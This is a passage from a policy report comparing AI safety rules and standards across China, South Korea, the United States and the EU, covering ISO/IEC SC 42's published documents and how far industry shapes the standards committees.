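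Article 32 requires operators of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. These duties are binding, but the Act does not state how much risk may remain.

The Korean decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which determines who has the duty but not how safe the system has to be. The decree also lets the ministry add further conditions. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with one trillion parameters reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. An inspector can check from training records whether a model reaches the threshold, but a smaller model may be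 more dangerous than a larger one. When the Act took effect, officials said they knew of no model that met all the conditions.

The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company that can afford to train a model of this size, the order is a much greater threat than the fine.

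The following table applies the six questions to one clause from each country.

| Question | China: GB/T 45654, clause 5.2 a) | United States: NIST framework, Measure 2.6 | South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the verb binding? | Yes in the text, though the standard is "recommended" | No, it describes an outcome | Yes, by law |
| System or organisation? | The model's output | The system | The operator |
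| Who sets the limit? | The standard: 90% | The organisation | Nobody in advance |
| Is there a repeatable test? | Partly; the method is for reference and the judging rules are open | No | No |
| Can an outsider check? | Authorities and assessors can | Only if the company agrees | The ministry receives the results |
| Does failure stop release? | It can, through the filing process | Only if the company decides so | Not automatically; the ministry can order corrections |

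Only the Chinese clause has a measure and a limit, and only the Korean one was written by a legislature, but neither feature makes a system safe. The Korean ministry could turn Article 32 into a performance requirement by notice, without going back to parliament. NIST could not do the same with Measure 2.6 unless a law or contract made the result binding.

### Japan, the United Kingdom, Singapore and India

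The other large users of standards mostly prefer voluntary texts, and they differ in what stands behind those texts.

| Country | Main approach | What gives a requirement force |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | A 2025 law that promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate; government guidelines for business | No penalties in the AI law; existing laws and public pressure |
| United Kingdom | Five principles, set out in a 2023 white paper, for existing regulators to apply | The powers of each sector's regulator |
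| Singapore | Model governance frameworks and AI Verify, a testing toolkit | Customers and public buyers who ask for results |
| India | National guidelines of 2025 that favour existing law; separate rules for labelling synthetic media | Platform rules for labels; otherwise existing law |

National rules can lose a numerical requirement during drafting, as India's did. In October 2025 its government proposed that a label cover at least 10% of a synthetic image's area, but it dropped the figure from the final rules of February 2026, which call for a prominent label instead. China kept its 5% figure, which refers to the height of the letters. Four characters 54 pixels high cover well under 1% of the example image above, so the Chinese and Indian percentages were never comparable.

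### Does competition between countries weaken requirements?

Many people fear that countries will compete for AI investment by lowering their requirements. Companies warn a government that they will build their laboratories in a rival country with looser rules or release their products late, so the government weakens its rules. The rival then has a reason to weaken its own rules further, and each government ends up with less protection than it would have chosen alone.

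The race to the bottom is a more serious worry for duties on research and training than for most product standards. If a country regulates how companies train models on its territory, a company can avoid the rules by training them abroad. But if the country regulates what companies sell to its residents, as with the medical chatbot's limit of 0.1% wrong doses, a company that moves its laboratory still has to comply or give up those customers.

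The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, South Korea suspended its fines, and India gave up its 10%. These decisions fit the argument that foreign competition weakens national rules, but they are weak evidence for it. The EU's standards were late, which would have been a reason for delay even without a rival, and domestic companies ask for weaker rules whether or not they could move abroad.

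China did not retreat in the same way. CSET's editors report that the final version of GB/T 45654 contains much more detail on good practice than an earlier draft, including on personal data and copyright. The government made it a national standard during the cut-throat competition the editors describe. The standard's uneven use of numbers suggests that a government worried about political content may accept higher commercial costs to control it than to improve accuracy.

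### Can strict markets pull others up?

The political scientist David Vogel made the opposite argument in *Trading Up* (1995). California set strict limits on car emissions, and carmakers met them to keep selling in the state. Once they had paid for cleaner engines, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere, and some had reason to support rules that would burden competitors who had not yet invested. Vogel found this pattern mainly in rules for products. He thought the effect of trade on standards depended heavily on whether a rich and powerful market wanted them raised.

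The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the idea for the EU in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. In Bradford's account, a jurisdiction can set rules for the world without a treaty if it has a large market, a capable regulator and the will to be strict. It also has to regulate something that cannot move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for other markets. Other governments may later copy the rule into their own law, but companies can follow it worldwide even if no other government does so.

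The condition about separate versions is the hardest one for AI to meet. Suppose that a company earns a yearly profit L in markets with lax rules, that applying the strict rule there would cost it a share k of that profit, and that maintaining a separate version costs F a year. It will use the strict version everywhere if

k × L < F.

With k = 1% and F = $2 million, a company that earns $100 million in lax markets would lose $1 million by following the strict rule everywhere, which is less than the cost of a second version. A company that earns $1 billion there would lose $10 million, so it would probably make two versions. If this simple model is right, the largest AI companies are the least likely to follow a strict rule abroad, unless separating the versions is technically difficult.

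In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide, but in 2024 Apple delayed a set of AI features in the EU and Meta withheld a multimodal model there, both citing European regulation. The 2024 decisions concerned competition and data protection rules, not AI safety, but they show that AI companies can treat the EU as a separate market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, predicted that the EU's AI rules would spread in part, more for some kinds of system and requirement than for others.

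Whether a national requirement affects models used abroad depends partly on how companies meet it. A label or an output filter is easy to switch off outside the country that demands it, while properties that come from training are harder to remove. China's 90% rule applies to raw output, so a company has to meet it largely through training. If the company then publishes the model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, some of the effect reaches users abroad, who may get a model that is less likely to help with violence and also less willing to discuss Chinese politics. A strict market can therefore spread its own idea of safety to other countries, which is not always an improvement.

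### The case for one international standard

Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI safety advocates should work through international standards bodies. International standards can spread good practice across borders because trade rules and customers give companies reasons to adopt them. They can also help rival states and laboratories trust one another, because each can see which practices the others claim to follow and auditors can check those claims. The standards bodies already exist, so work can begin without a new treaty.

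Cihon warned that market demand, which produces standards that help companies trade, might not produce standards for cautious research or responsible release. The laboratories that said they cared most about these aims were largely absent from the standards committees. Cihon urged them to take part and to develop their own safety practices into texts the committees could adopt.

The following year Cihon, with Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, examined the drawbacks of centralised AI governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body can prevent companies and states from choosing whichever forum suits them best, but it can also be slow. It must also choose between depth and breadth, because strict rules may keep important countries out and rules that everyone accepts may require little. This is a problem for Cihon's earlier proposal, because a shared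 standard builds trust only if the states that distrust one another have adopted it.

Later events support both the proposal and the objection. Companies in many countries can now use ISO/IEC 42001, but the EU asked for a standard of its own, and China put its pass rate in a national standard. An international committee seems unlikely to agree on China's 31 risks. It could more easily agree on how to build a question bank, draw a sample and report the failures, leaving each country to choose its own categories and limits. Results would then be comparable even where requirements differed.

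### Mapping documents

Until countries agree on a single text, companies need a way to work with several. A crosswalk, or mapping document, matches the clauses of one framework with those of another. NIST has published crosswalks between its framework and each of ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify and Japan's guidelines for business. A company that has evidence for one framework can use a crosswalk to find where the same evidence may serve for the other.

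Most tables of this kind match clauses by topic, which is dangerous because clauses on the same topic can set different requirements. GB/T 45654's clause 5.2 a) and NIST's Measure 2.6 both concern the safety of a system's behaviour, so a table could reasonably list them in the same row. But a company that meets the NIST outcome may never have drawn the random sample of 1,000 questions that GB/T 45654 requires, and a model with a 90% pass rate on that sample may still pose more risk than a hospital will tolerate. If a regulator or customer treats the row as proof of equivalence, the company can choose whichever clause is easier to meet, and the stricter one loses its effect without being amended.

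Errors also add up when people combine tables. Suppose framework A covers eight of the ten requirements in framework B, and B covers eight of the ten in framework C. The two requirements that A lacks may be among the eight that B shares with C. In that case, A covers only six of C's ten, even though each table shows 80% coverage.

A crosswalk can raise the effective requirement if it shows the gaps. For each pair of clauses, its author would state whether meeting the first is enough to meet the second, whether the reverse is true, and what evidence is missing. A company with NIST documentation would learn that it still needs a question bank, a sample and a 90% result before it can claim to meet the Chinese clause. Compliance staff will find this crosswalk less convenient because many of its rows will identify more work for them.

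### Mutual recognition

A crosswalk has no legal effect by itself, whereas under mutual recognition governments agree to accept either each other's checks or each other's rules.

Suppose country A allows a medical chatbot a 0.1% rate of wrong doses and country B allows 1%. If they recognise each other's tests, a laboratory in B can test the chatbot against A's 0.1% limit, and A accepts the result. If they recognise each other's rules, the company can certify the chatbot in B and sell it in A, so the effective limit in A becomes 1%. The EU's trade agreements with outside countries have generally recognised tests. Within the EU, goods lawfully sold in one member country may in general be sold in the others, but common rules and courts limit how much this can weaken protection.

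An agreement to recognise only test results can also weaken a requirement if laboratories differ in quality. Suppose a bad chatbot has a 5% chance of passing at a careful laboratory and a 15% chance at a careless one. The company can choose the careless one. If it can try both without disclosing a failure, and the results are independent, its chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19%. Such an agreement therefore needs common rules for approving laboratories and a shared record of failed attempts.

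AI does not yet have many organisations that could take part. In the United States, safety claims still depend entirely on evaluations by AI companies or vendors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). That overstates it, since CAISI evaluates some advanced models itself, but a foreign regulator would have good reason to hesitate before accepting a report from a tester the developer had picked and paid. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators, which would also give other countries an accreditation to recognise.

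Where good laboratories exist, recognition can make a requirement stronger. A small country that could never test advanced models itself can rely on a foreign test result instead of a company's promise, and a developer that runs one test instead of five can make that test longer. Singapore labels internet-connected consumer devices at four levels of security, and its agreements with Finland and Germany tie each foreign label to a particular level. A German label counts as meeting Singapore's second level, so it does not help a manufacturer that wants the fourth. AI regulators could copy this approach once they have levels to compare, which requires clauses that state a limit.

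## What the international AI committee, SC 42, has produced

Countries could compare their requirements more easily if an international standard contained levels and limits. SC 42 is the obvious body to write one. Its parent committee for information technology decided at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok to create it, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. ANSI, the US standards body, runs the secretariat. Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired the committee from the start and, according to ISO, will stay until the end of 2027.

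The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members, six published documents and 22 in development. By September 2024 the committee had 32 published documents and 44 active projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). The plan lists 25 observing members and has two different figures for participating members, 40 and 45. In June 2026 ISO's catalogue listed 43 published documents and 49 in development. Five of the 43 belong to a big-data programme that SC 42 took over in 2018.

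### Sorting the catalogue

SC 42 has published 43 documents: 22 International Standards, seven Technical Specifications and 14 Technical Reports. The Technical Reports, about a third of the total, cannot contain requirements.

The type of a document says little about its content, but nearly every one has a scope statement, which iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, the committee's page at an online seller of standards, reproduces. Counting each document once, by the main subject of its scope statement (or of its title, in two cases), gives these groups:

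| Main content | Documents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, concepts, use cases and surveys | 18 | ISO/IEC 22989 (terms), TR 24030 (use cases) |
| Guidance on design, risk or a particular problem | 10 | ISO/IEC 23894 (risk management), TS 12791 (bias) |
| Management systems and organisational processes | 8 | ISO/IEC 42001 (management system), ISO/IEC 5338 (life cycle) |
| Methods for testing or measuring | 7 | ISO/IEC 24029-2 (robustness), TS 4213 (classification performance) |
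| Limits that a system has to meet | 0 | None |

Another reader might classify four or five documents differently within the first four rows. For example, TS 8200, on controllability, counts as guidance here although it also has a clause of requirements. The count of zero is more certain because no scope statement mentions a limit on a system. A clause somewhere could still contain one, but if a document were built around a limit, its scope statement would presumably mention it.

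Some of the scope statements exclude limits. The scope statement for TR 24028, a survey of trustworthiness, excludes "levels of trustworthiness". ISO/IEC 5259-3 sets requirements for managing data quality, but its scope statement excludes detailed methods and metrics.

The projects in development focus more on testing. They include specifications for assessing reliability, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and judging the quality of generated text. As of June 2026, none of the three had reached a first committee draft. Guidance on the risks of generative AI had reached a committee draft, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

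### ISO/IEC 42001: a management system

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, which came out on 18 December 2023. India has adopted it word for word, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the same clauses. The core of the standard is a cycle:

1. The company sets risk criteria, which separate the risks it will accept from those it will not.
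2. It assesses what its AI systems could do to the company, to individuals and to society, and compares the results with its criteria.
3. It chooses controls, meaning measures that change a risk, and checks them against a list of 38 in an annex. It then writes down which of these it uses and why it leaves out the rest.
4. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts the risk that remains.
5. The company monitors the results, audits itself at planned intervals and corrects what went wrong.

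The clauses behind these steps use "shall", but they let the company decide how much risk to accept, as NIST's framework does. The maker of the medical chatbot could tolerate one wrong dose in ten because a doctor checks each answer, record the likely consequences, choose a warning label as its control and have a manager accept the remaining risk. An auditor might well find this reasoning poor, but the clauses set no error rate that the chatbot must meet.

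The closest thing to a condition for release is a control in the annex, under which the company has to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". The company writes those requirements, and it may leave the control out if it can justify doing so, because the annex does not make every control mandatory.

So the standard does well on only two of the six questions, because its requirements are worded as binding and an outside auditor can examine the records. But the duties fall on the organisation, which sets its own limits. No clause prescribes a repeatable test of the system, and a bad result does not stop release if management accepts the risk.

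The standard still has some value. It requires a company to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to document who accepted which risk, which could matter a great deal in court after an accident. The company's AI policy must also include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. If a law or a hospital's contract limits wrong doses to 0.1%, the management system gives the company a way to keep track of that limit, but the standard doesn't set one itself.

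### Why the Commission found it unsuitable for the AI Act

The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, although adopting it would have saved Europe a good deal of work. The Commission's reasons were that the standard and the Act are based on different concepts of risk and that their management systems have different objectives.

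ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", where an effect is any departure from what was expected, good or bad. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. According to webinar slides comparing the two approaches (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), the Act's definition agrees with other EU product law and with ISO's own guide on safety, Guide 51. ISO therefore already uses both concepts, and SC 42 adopted the one from general business management.

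Suppose the maker of the medical chatbot is considering a filter that blocks doubtful dosing answers. The company expects four serious injuries a year without the filter and one with it. The filter would cost €3 million a year in lost sales, and the company expects to pay €500,000 in compensation for each injury.

Under the Act's definition, the filter cuts the risk by three quarters. Lost sales do not count towards the risk because they are not harm to anyone's health, safety or rights. Under the broader definition, lower sales and injured patients are both effects of uncertainty on the company's plans, and the company can list them in the same risk register. If the company counts only money, the filter saves €1.5 million in compensation but loses €3 million in sales, leaving the company €1.5 million worse off.

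ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider consequences for individuals and societies, and it does not prescribe this calculation. Another note lets them adopt Guide 51's definition of risk, which would make the filter look as it does under the Act, but it leaves the choice of definition to them. A regulator can't rely on a standard that lets the regulated company decide whether "risk" means danger to patients.

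The Act doesn't set a maximum number of injuries either, and the provider still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The two texts differ in what a provider has to consider when making that judgment, but neither sets a level of risk at which a product becomes too dangerous to sell.

ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", whereas Article 17 is meant to ensure that the provider complies with the Act. *EN 18286*, a presentation for BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), lists what the Article needs and the international standard lacks, including a strategy for regulatory compliance and procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities. It also reports a high overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard written for Article 17, EN 18286, in the clauses on leadership, planning, support and internal review.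 BSI sells services for both standards, so it has some interest in presenting them as complements, but the overlap is plain from the clause headings. The European standard adds duties for each AI system to these shared clauses.

SC 42 approved the plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and wrote the standard for companies everywhere. The Commission's finding concerns one Article of the Act, so it is not evidence that the standard is bad at what it was designed for. Still, the finding shows that a document full of "shall" clauses, approved by national bodies from around the world, could not do what a legislator needed.

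Europe has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 anyway. JTC 21 released it for comment in November 2025, and iTeh's *Information technology* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition with the European "EN" prefix. The prefix alone does not give the standard a presumption of conformity.

### Risk, robustness, control and bias

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is a guidance document on managing AI risks. Any organisation may adapt the guidance to its own circumstances. Europe adopted the standard unchanged in February 2024, according to iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024).

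The more technical 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, roughly whether a network keeps giving the right kind of answer when its input changes a little. Part 1, a Technical Report, surveys existing methods. Part 2, an International Standard, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove a property mathematically. Part 3, on statistical methods, had completed its international enquiry ballot by June 2026 but had not yet been published.

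A proof can cover far more cases than a test. Take a network f that classifies photographs of moles, and a photograph x. A typical robustness property is

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

If the photograph has 10,000 grey pixels and ε is two steps of brightness, each pixel can take five values, which gives 5¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ images, or about 10⁶˒⁹⁹⁰. No laboratory could test them all, but a formal method can sometimes prove the property for the whole set. The proof shows only that the answer is stable, so the network may still mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole in every image. Someone also has to choose ε and decide how many photographs need a proof. The scope of Part 2 covers the methodology, with no mention of a minimum for either.

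SC 42 published TS 8200, on controllability, in April 2024. It concerns whether a person or another outside agent can observe an AI system, intervene and take over. It defines useful terms, such as "control point" (a place in the interface, like a switch, where someone can apply control) and "safe state". Its chapters cover handing over control, estimating the resources a handover uses, and testing whether control works.

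The specification has a clause headed "Requirements on controllability of AI systems", but its introduction describes the document as "primarily intended as a guidance", according to iTeh's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The introduction also says that a transfer of control should ideally happen within "reasonable" limits of time, energy and complexity, and it does not assume who or what will be in charge. A product committee could use the same terms to write a much stricter requirement, such as "After a stop command, the system shall reach a safe state within 0.5 seconds in 299 out of 299 random trials." The committee would have to choose both the time limit and the number of trials.

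TS 12791, a published specification, deals with unwanted bias in systems that sort cases into classes or predict numbers. Its stated scope covers techniques for reducing bias at every stage of a system's life. Suppose a hiring program shortlists 50% of men and 35% of women, and the employer uses one of these techniques to raise the second figure to 38%. The employer has treated the bias, but needs another source to judge whether the remaining gap is acceptable. American employment guidelines of 1978 used a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign, and the program's ratio, though up from 0.70 to 0.76, is still below that. Four fifths may not be the right threshold, but stating one lets people argue about it. The specification's scope also leaves out systems that generate text, which many employers now use to summarise applications.

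### Functional safety: from a report to requirements

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand comes near. SC 42 approved a project on AI and functional safety in April 2020. The project led to TR 5469, which describes risks and available methods but contains no requirements because it is a Technical Report.

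Its successor, TS 22440, will be a Technical Specification rather than an International Standard. It has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. SC 42 is writing it with the IEC committee responsible for functional safety in industry. All three parts were still committee drafts in June 2026, more than six years after the first project began.

This is the project most likely to produce a limit on a system, because international committees have already agreed on numerical limits in functional safety. The field's general standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four levels. For functions in continuous use, the lowest level allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million hours, and the highest allows fewer than one in 100 million hours.

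It is much harder to show that a neural network meets a failure-rate limit than to show that conventional equipment does. To demonstrate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a component fails less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years on one machine. Engineers of conventional equipment avoid such long tests by analysing the design and the known failure rates of its parts, but a neural network has no such parts. TR 5469 describes one alternative, which is to surround the network with conventional safety functions. A requirement could then set the limit for the whole system.

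### Logging: the work that Europe is taking up

ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logs an AI system keeps of its own operation. It matters for the AI Act because Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. ISO and CEN put the draft through parallel ballots so one text could become both an international and a European standard. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard reached the final-draft stage in the spring of 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September.

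The November 2025 ballot draft, partly reproduced in iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, contains real requirements. Logging functions "shall enable the recording of events" that help identify situations where the system could present a risk. The logs must represent those events accurately. The technical documentation must explain and justify how the provider decided which events are relevant, and what happens if the log's memory is full.

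Other clauses are looser. The provider chooses which events to record based on its own risk management, and records inputs and outputs as often as "technically feasible" and useful for managing risk. The draft only recommends timestamps, though any timestamp must be as accurate and precise as "appropriate".

The draft does better than ISO/IEC 42001 on the six questions. Its main verbs are binding, and many of its duties concern what the system does. It allows a partly repeatable test, because once the provider has listed the relevant events, a tester can trigger one and look for the log entry. Its section on third-party access to logs also makes outside checks more practical. But the provider still decides which events to list. A chatbot could log every software crash and no wrong doses, if its provider could justify that selection. The draft itself also does not prevent the release of a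 system with poor logs, so the AI Act would have to do that.

The choice of risk management standard raises the same problem that the Commission found in ISO/IEC 42001. The draft logging standard gives two examples that a provider can use, ISO/IEC 23894 and the European draft prEN 18228. ISO/IEC 23894 follows the business tradition of treating risk as uncertainty, while prEN 18228 is being written for the Act, which is concerned with harm. Two providers could therefore follow the same logging standard and record different events because they mean different things by "risk".

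Europe's solution is to pair the international text with one of its own. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the European draft prEN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and adds requirements on which events to identify, what logs have to support after a product is on the market, and how to treat remote biometric identification. This is a good but modest use of an international standard, in which SC 42 provides the shared technical base and the European committee connects it to the law.

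### Did the vocabulary have to come first?

SC 42's business plan reasonably explains its catalogue as a platform of general standards, including terminology, use cases and frameworks, on which others can build. Committees for particular sectors would then set limits. SC 42 has formal links with those for medical equipment and railways, and its mandate includes giving guidance to such committees.

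They do need common terms and methods, and some of these are already in use. Naderi and colleagues state that BSI takes several of the measures in its AI testing service from SC 42 documents, including TS 4213 on classification and the reports on bias and robustness. A laboratory can use those measures to test against a customer's limit, even though SC 42 set no limits itself.

The explanation fits the committee's first years better than its recent ones. In October 2019, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 asked two working groups to study how to express "requirements and acceptance criteria" for AI systems, which is almost exactly what its catalogue lacks. Nearly seven years later, no published document or listed project had acceptance criteria in its title. In 2024, one working group included evaluation criteria for trustworthy AI among its ideas for the future, but the June 2026 catalogue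 shows no project of that name.

ISO/IEC 42001 is also hard to reconcile with the argument that methods have to come before requirements, which implies that a standard companies can be certified against should have come late. SC 42 published it in 2023, when it had not yet finished, or in some cases started, its general specification on testing AI systems, its statistical methods for robustness and its work on red teaming. The standard came earlier because ISO already had a common structure for management clauses, with fixed headings and much fixed text, which made them quicker to write, and because companies wanted a certificate to show customers. Neither reason has much to do with which document would do most for safety.

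The more serious gap may be between committees. SC 42 can leave limits to the sector committees, and they can wait for SC 42 to finish its methods, so each has a good reason not to set a numerical limit. TS 22440 is a joint text of both kinds of committee. If its first part specifies the failure rate an AI safety function may have, or how to derive a rate and prove that the function meets it, the groundwork will have led to a requirement that an inspector can use.

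## Who sits on the committees and whether industry controls them

A blunter explanation for the missing limits in SC 42's catalogue is that many committee members work for companies that would have to meet them. Counting seats doesn't show how much influence a company has, because one with ten seats may not affect the text at all, and a single well-placed editor can change a key clause. It still helps to know who the members are and how they get onto the committees.

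### How someone gets a seat

Anyone who wants a seat on JTC 21 or SC 42 usually has to join a national standards body first, pay its membership fee and get a place on its mirror committee. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls this a business-oriented model in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. A company with branches in several EU countries can join the standards body in each of them, while a charity with one office can usually join only one.

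At a hearing in March 2026, an adviser to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that fees create barriers for non-commercial bodies, according to highlights from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups (EESC, 2026). Experts also typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and plenary meetings move from country to country.

Time is probably the larger burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting her organisation's comments while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. Another expert, from a non-profit, needed nine months just to get access to the documents. An officer of one national AI committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards, although such committees can have more than a hundred members on paper.

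Suppose a committee has 100 members, 25 of them from large companies. If 12 of those 25 follow the work closely and 8 of the other 75 do, large companies supply a quarter of the members but 60% of the active ones.

Deadlines can shrink the active group further. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish six of its most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then give final comments. Some experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to take account of their concerns. The measure was a reasonable answer to a serious delay, but it favoured people whose employers had already paid them to attend for years.

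### The American committee for SC 42

The US mirror committee for SC 42 publishes a list of its members, which many such committees do not. INCITS, the organisation that runs the committee, listed 42 participants on its web page *Artificial Intelligence* on 19 April 2024. The membership may have changed since.

At least 25 of the 42 were companies, including Apple, IBM, Intel, Lockheed Martin, Microsoft and Nvidia. Five were federal bodies: NIST, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Security Agency and the departments of State and Homeland Security. There were two universities, and one group concerned with catastrophic risk, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. No trade union was on the list, and no well-known consumer or civil-rights organisation. (The Consumer Technology Association was, but it represents the technology industry.)

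OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were also missing from the US committee's membership list. Cihon had complained in 2019 that the laboratories most vocal about safety were largely absent from standards committees, and this was still true of the US committee five years later. Because so few developers of the most advanced models had joined it, it is harder to argue that they wrote the international AI standards to suit themselves.

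The list also shows that industry members can want very different things. Kaiser Permanente runs hospitals, so it might well prefer a strict limit on wrong doses in the chatbots it buys. Underwriters Laboratories sells product testing, so it earns more when standards require tests. A chatbot developer on the same committee could oppose both the strict limit and the required tests.

### The posts that matter most

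A working group's convenor runs its meetings and judges when it has reached consensus. The project editor drafts the text from contributions and comments. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the others then argue over a draft that the company can easily comply with.

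Company employees hold many of these posts. Corporate Europe Observatory found that SC 42's convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. It also found that the committee's chair, whom the US standards body supplies, was a vice president of Huawei's research arm. The country a delegate represents therefore doesn't reliably indicate who employs them. Of the seven ISO/IEC projects on JTC 21's programme with a named editor, six had an editor from a company, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

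National delegations cast the votes in JTC 21, so it also matters who leads them. According to the same investigation, people who work for Microsoft regularly lead at least three delegations. Under the rules, a head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but can still choose the tone and timing. "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object," one JTC 21 expert said.

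Companies can also amplify their views by having several employees in the same working group, where experts speak for themselves. Another anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points, which looked like consensus, but "they all have the same line manager". Dornier, speaking on the record, reported seeing an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another who worked for the same company. These accounts do not show how often this happens, but they suggest that a convenor who counts countries may overestimate the number of independent opinions.

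### Conflicting counts for JTC 21

Nobody has published an official count of the interests represented in JTC 21. In late 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory made its own by searching LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee and adding people whom others clearly described as members. It found 143 people. Companies employed 54 and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 came from civil society. The remaining 29 belonged to none of these groups.

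More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, and nearly a quarter came from American ones. Most European companies had one representative, but a few American firms had several, including Microsoft and IBM with four current employees each.

The European Commission acknowledged in its January 2025 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* that industry still made up the majority of participants. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025.

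| Source | Basis | Companies and consultancies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 people, mostly found on LinkedIn | 55% | 45% |
| European Commission, January 2025 | More than 200 registered experts, no official statistics | Industry is "the majority" | No figure |
| European Commission, February 2026 | Questionnaire on the working groups, launched March 2025 | No figure | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents are "more than half" |

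The figures can differ this much without anyone lying, most likely because of how consultants were counted. The Commission's summary of the questionnaire has a category for "independents" and does not mention consultancies, so a self-employed consultant may well have chosen "independent". Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies because consultants don't have to name the clients who pay them. Counting just 7 of its 24 consultants as independent would bring the companies-and-consultancies share of the 143 below half, and counting all 24 that way would put 62% outside industry.

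The sample also differed from the full committee. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 registered experts, including all 143 people in the sample, the sample missed 57. Companies and consultancies could then have made up anywhere from 39% of the committee, if they employed none of the missing experts, to about 68%, if they employed all of them. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias in who reports membership online. That seems too optimistic, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat.

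A questionnaire has the opposite problem, because people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to fill in a form about it. Suppose 110 of a committee's 200 experts work for industry. If 40% of them reply and 70% of the other 90 do, non-industry experts will be 59% of the respondents but only 45% of the committee. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many people had replied.

The Commission's earlier statement about a "majority" is no firmer. It was an impression, though one from officials who sat in the meetings. The Commission had access to the list of registered experts in January 2025, but it later told the Ombudsman that the list shows only which national body appointed each person, not their employer.

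The member lists of national committees are better evidence, because the national bodies publish them and those committees decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three. In France, industry held more than half the seats, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. In the United Kingdom, which still takes part in European standards work, industry also held more than half, and 2 of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and there were more branches of Philips than civil-society organisations. Few countries publish such lists, so these three may not be typical. But even if the questionnaire is right about who drafts the standards, companies probably hold most of the seats on the committees that decide several countries' votes.

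### Public money for consumers, workers, environmentalists and small firms

EU law tries to correct the imbalance by giving four organisations a right to take part in European standards work. They can comment and hold posts, but they cannot vote. The European Commission pays them yearly grants, which on average are:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
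|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Convenor of Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group; co-chair of the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mainly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chair of the inclusiveness task group |

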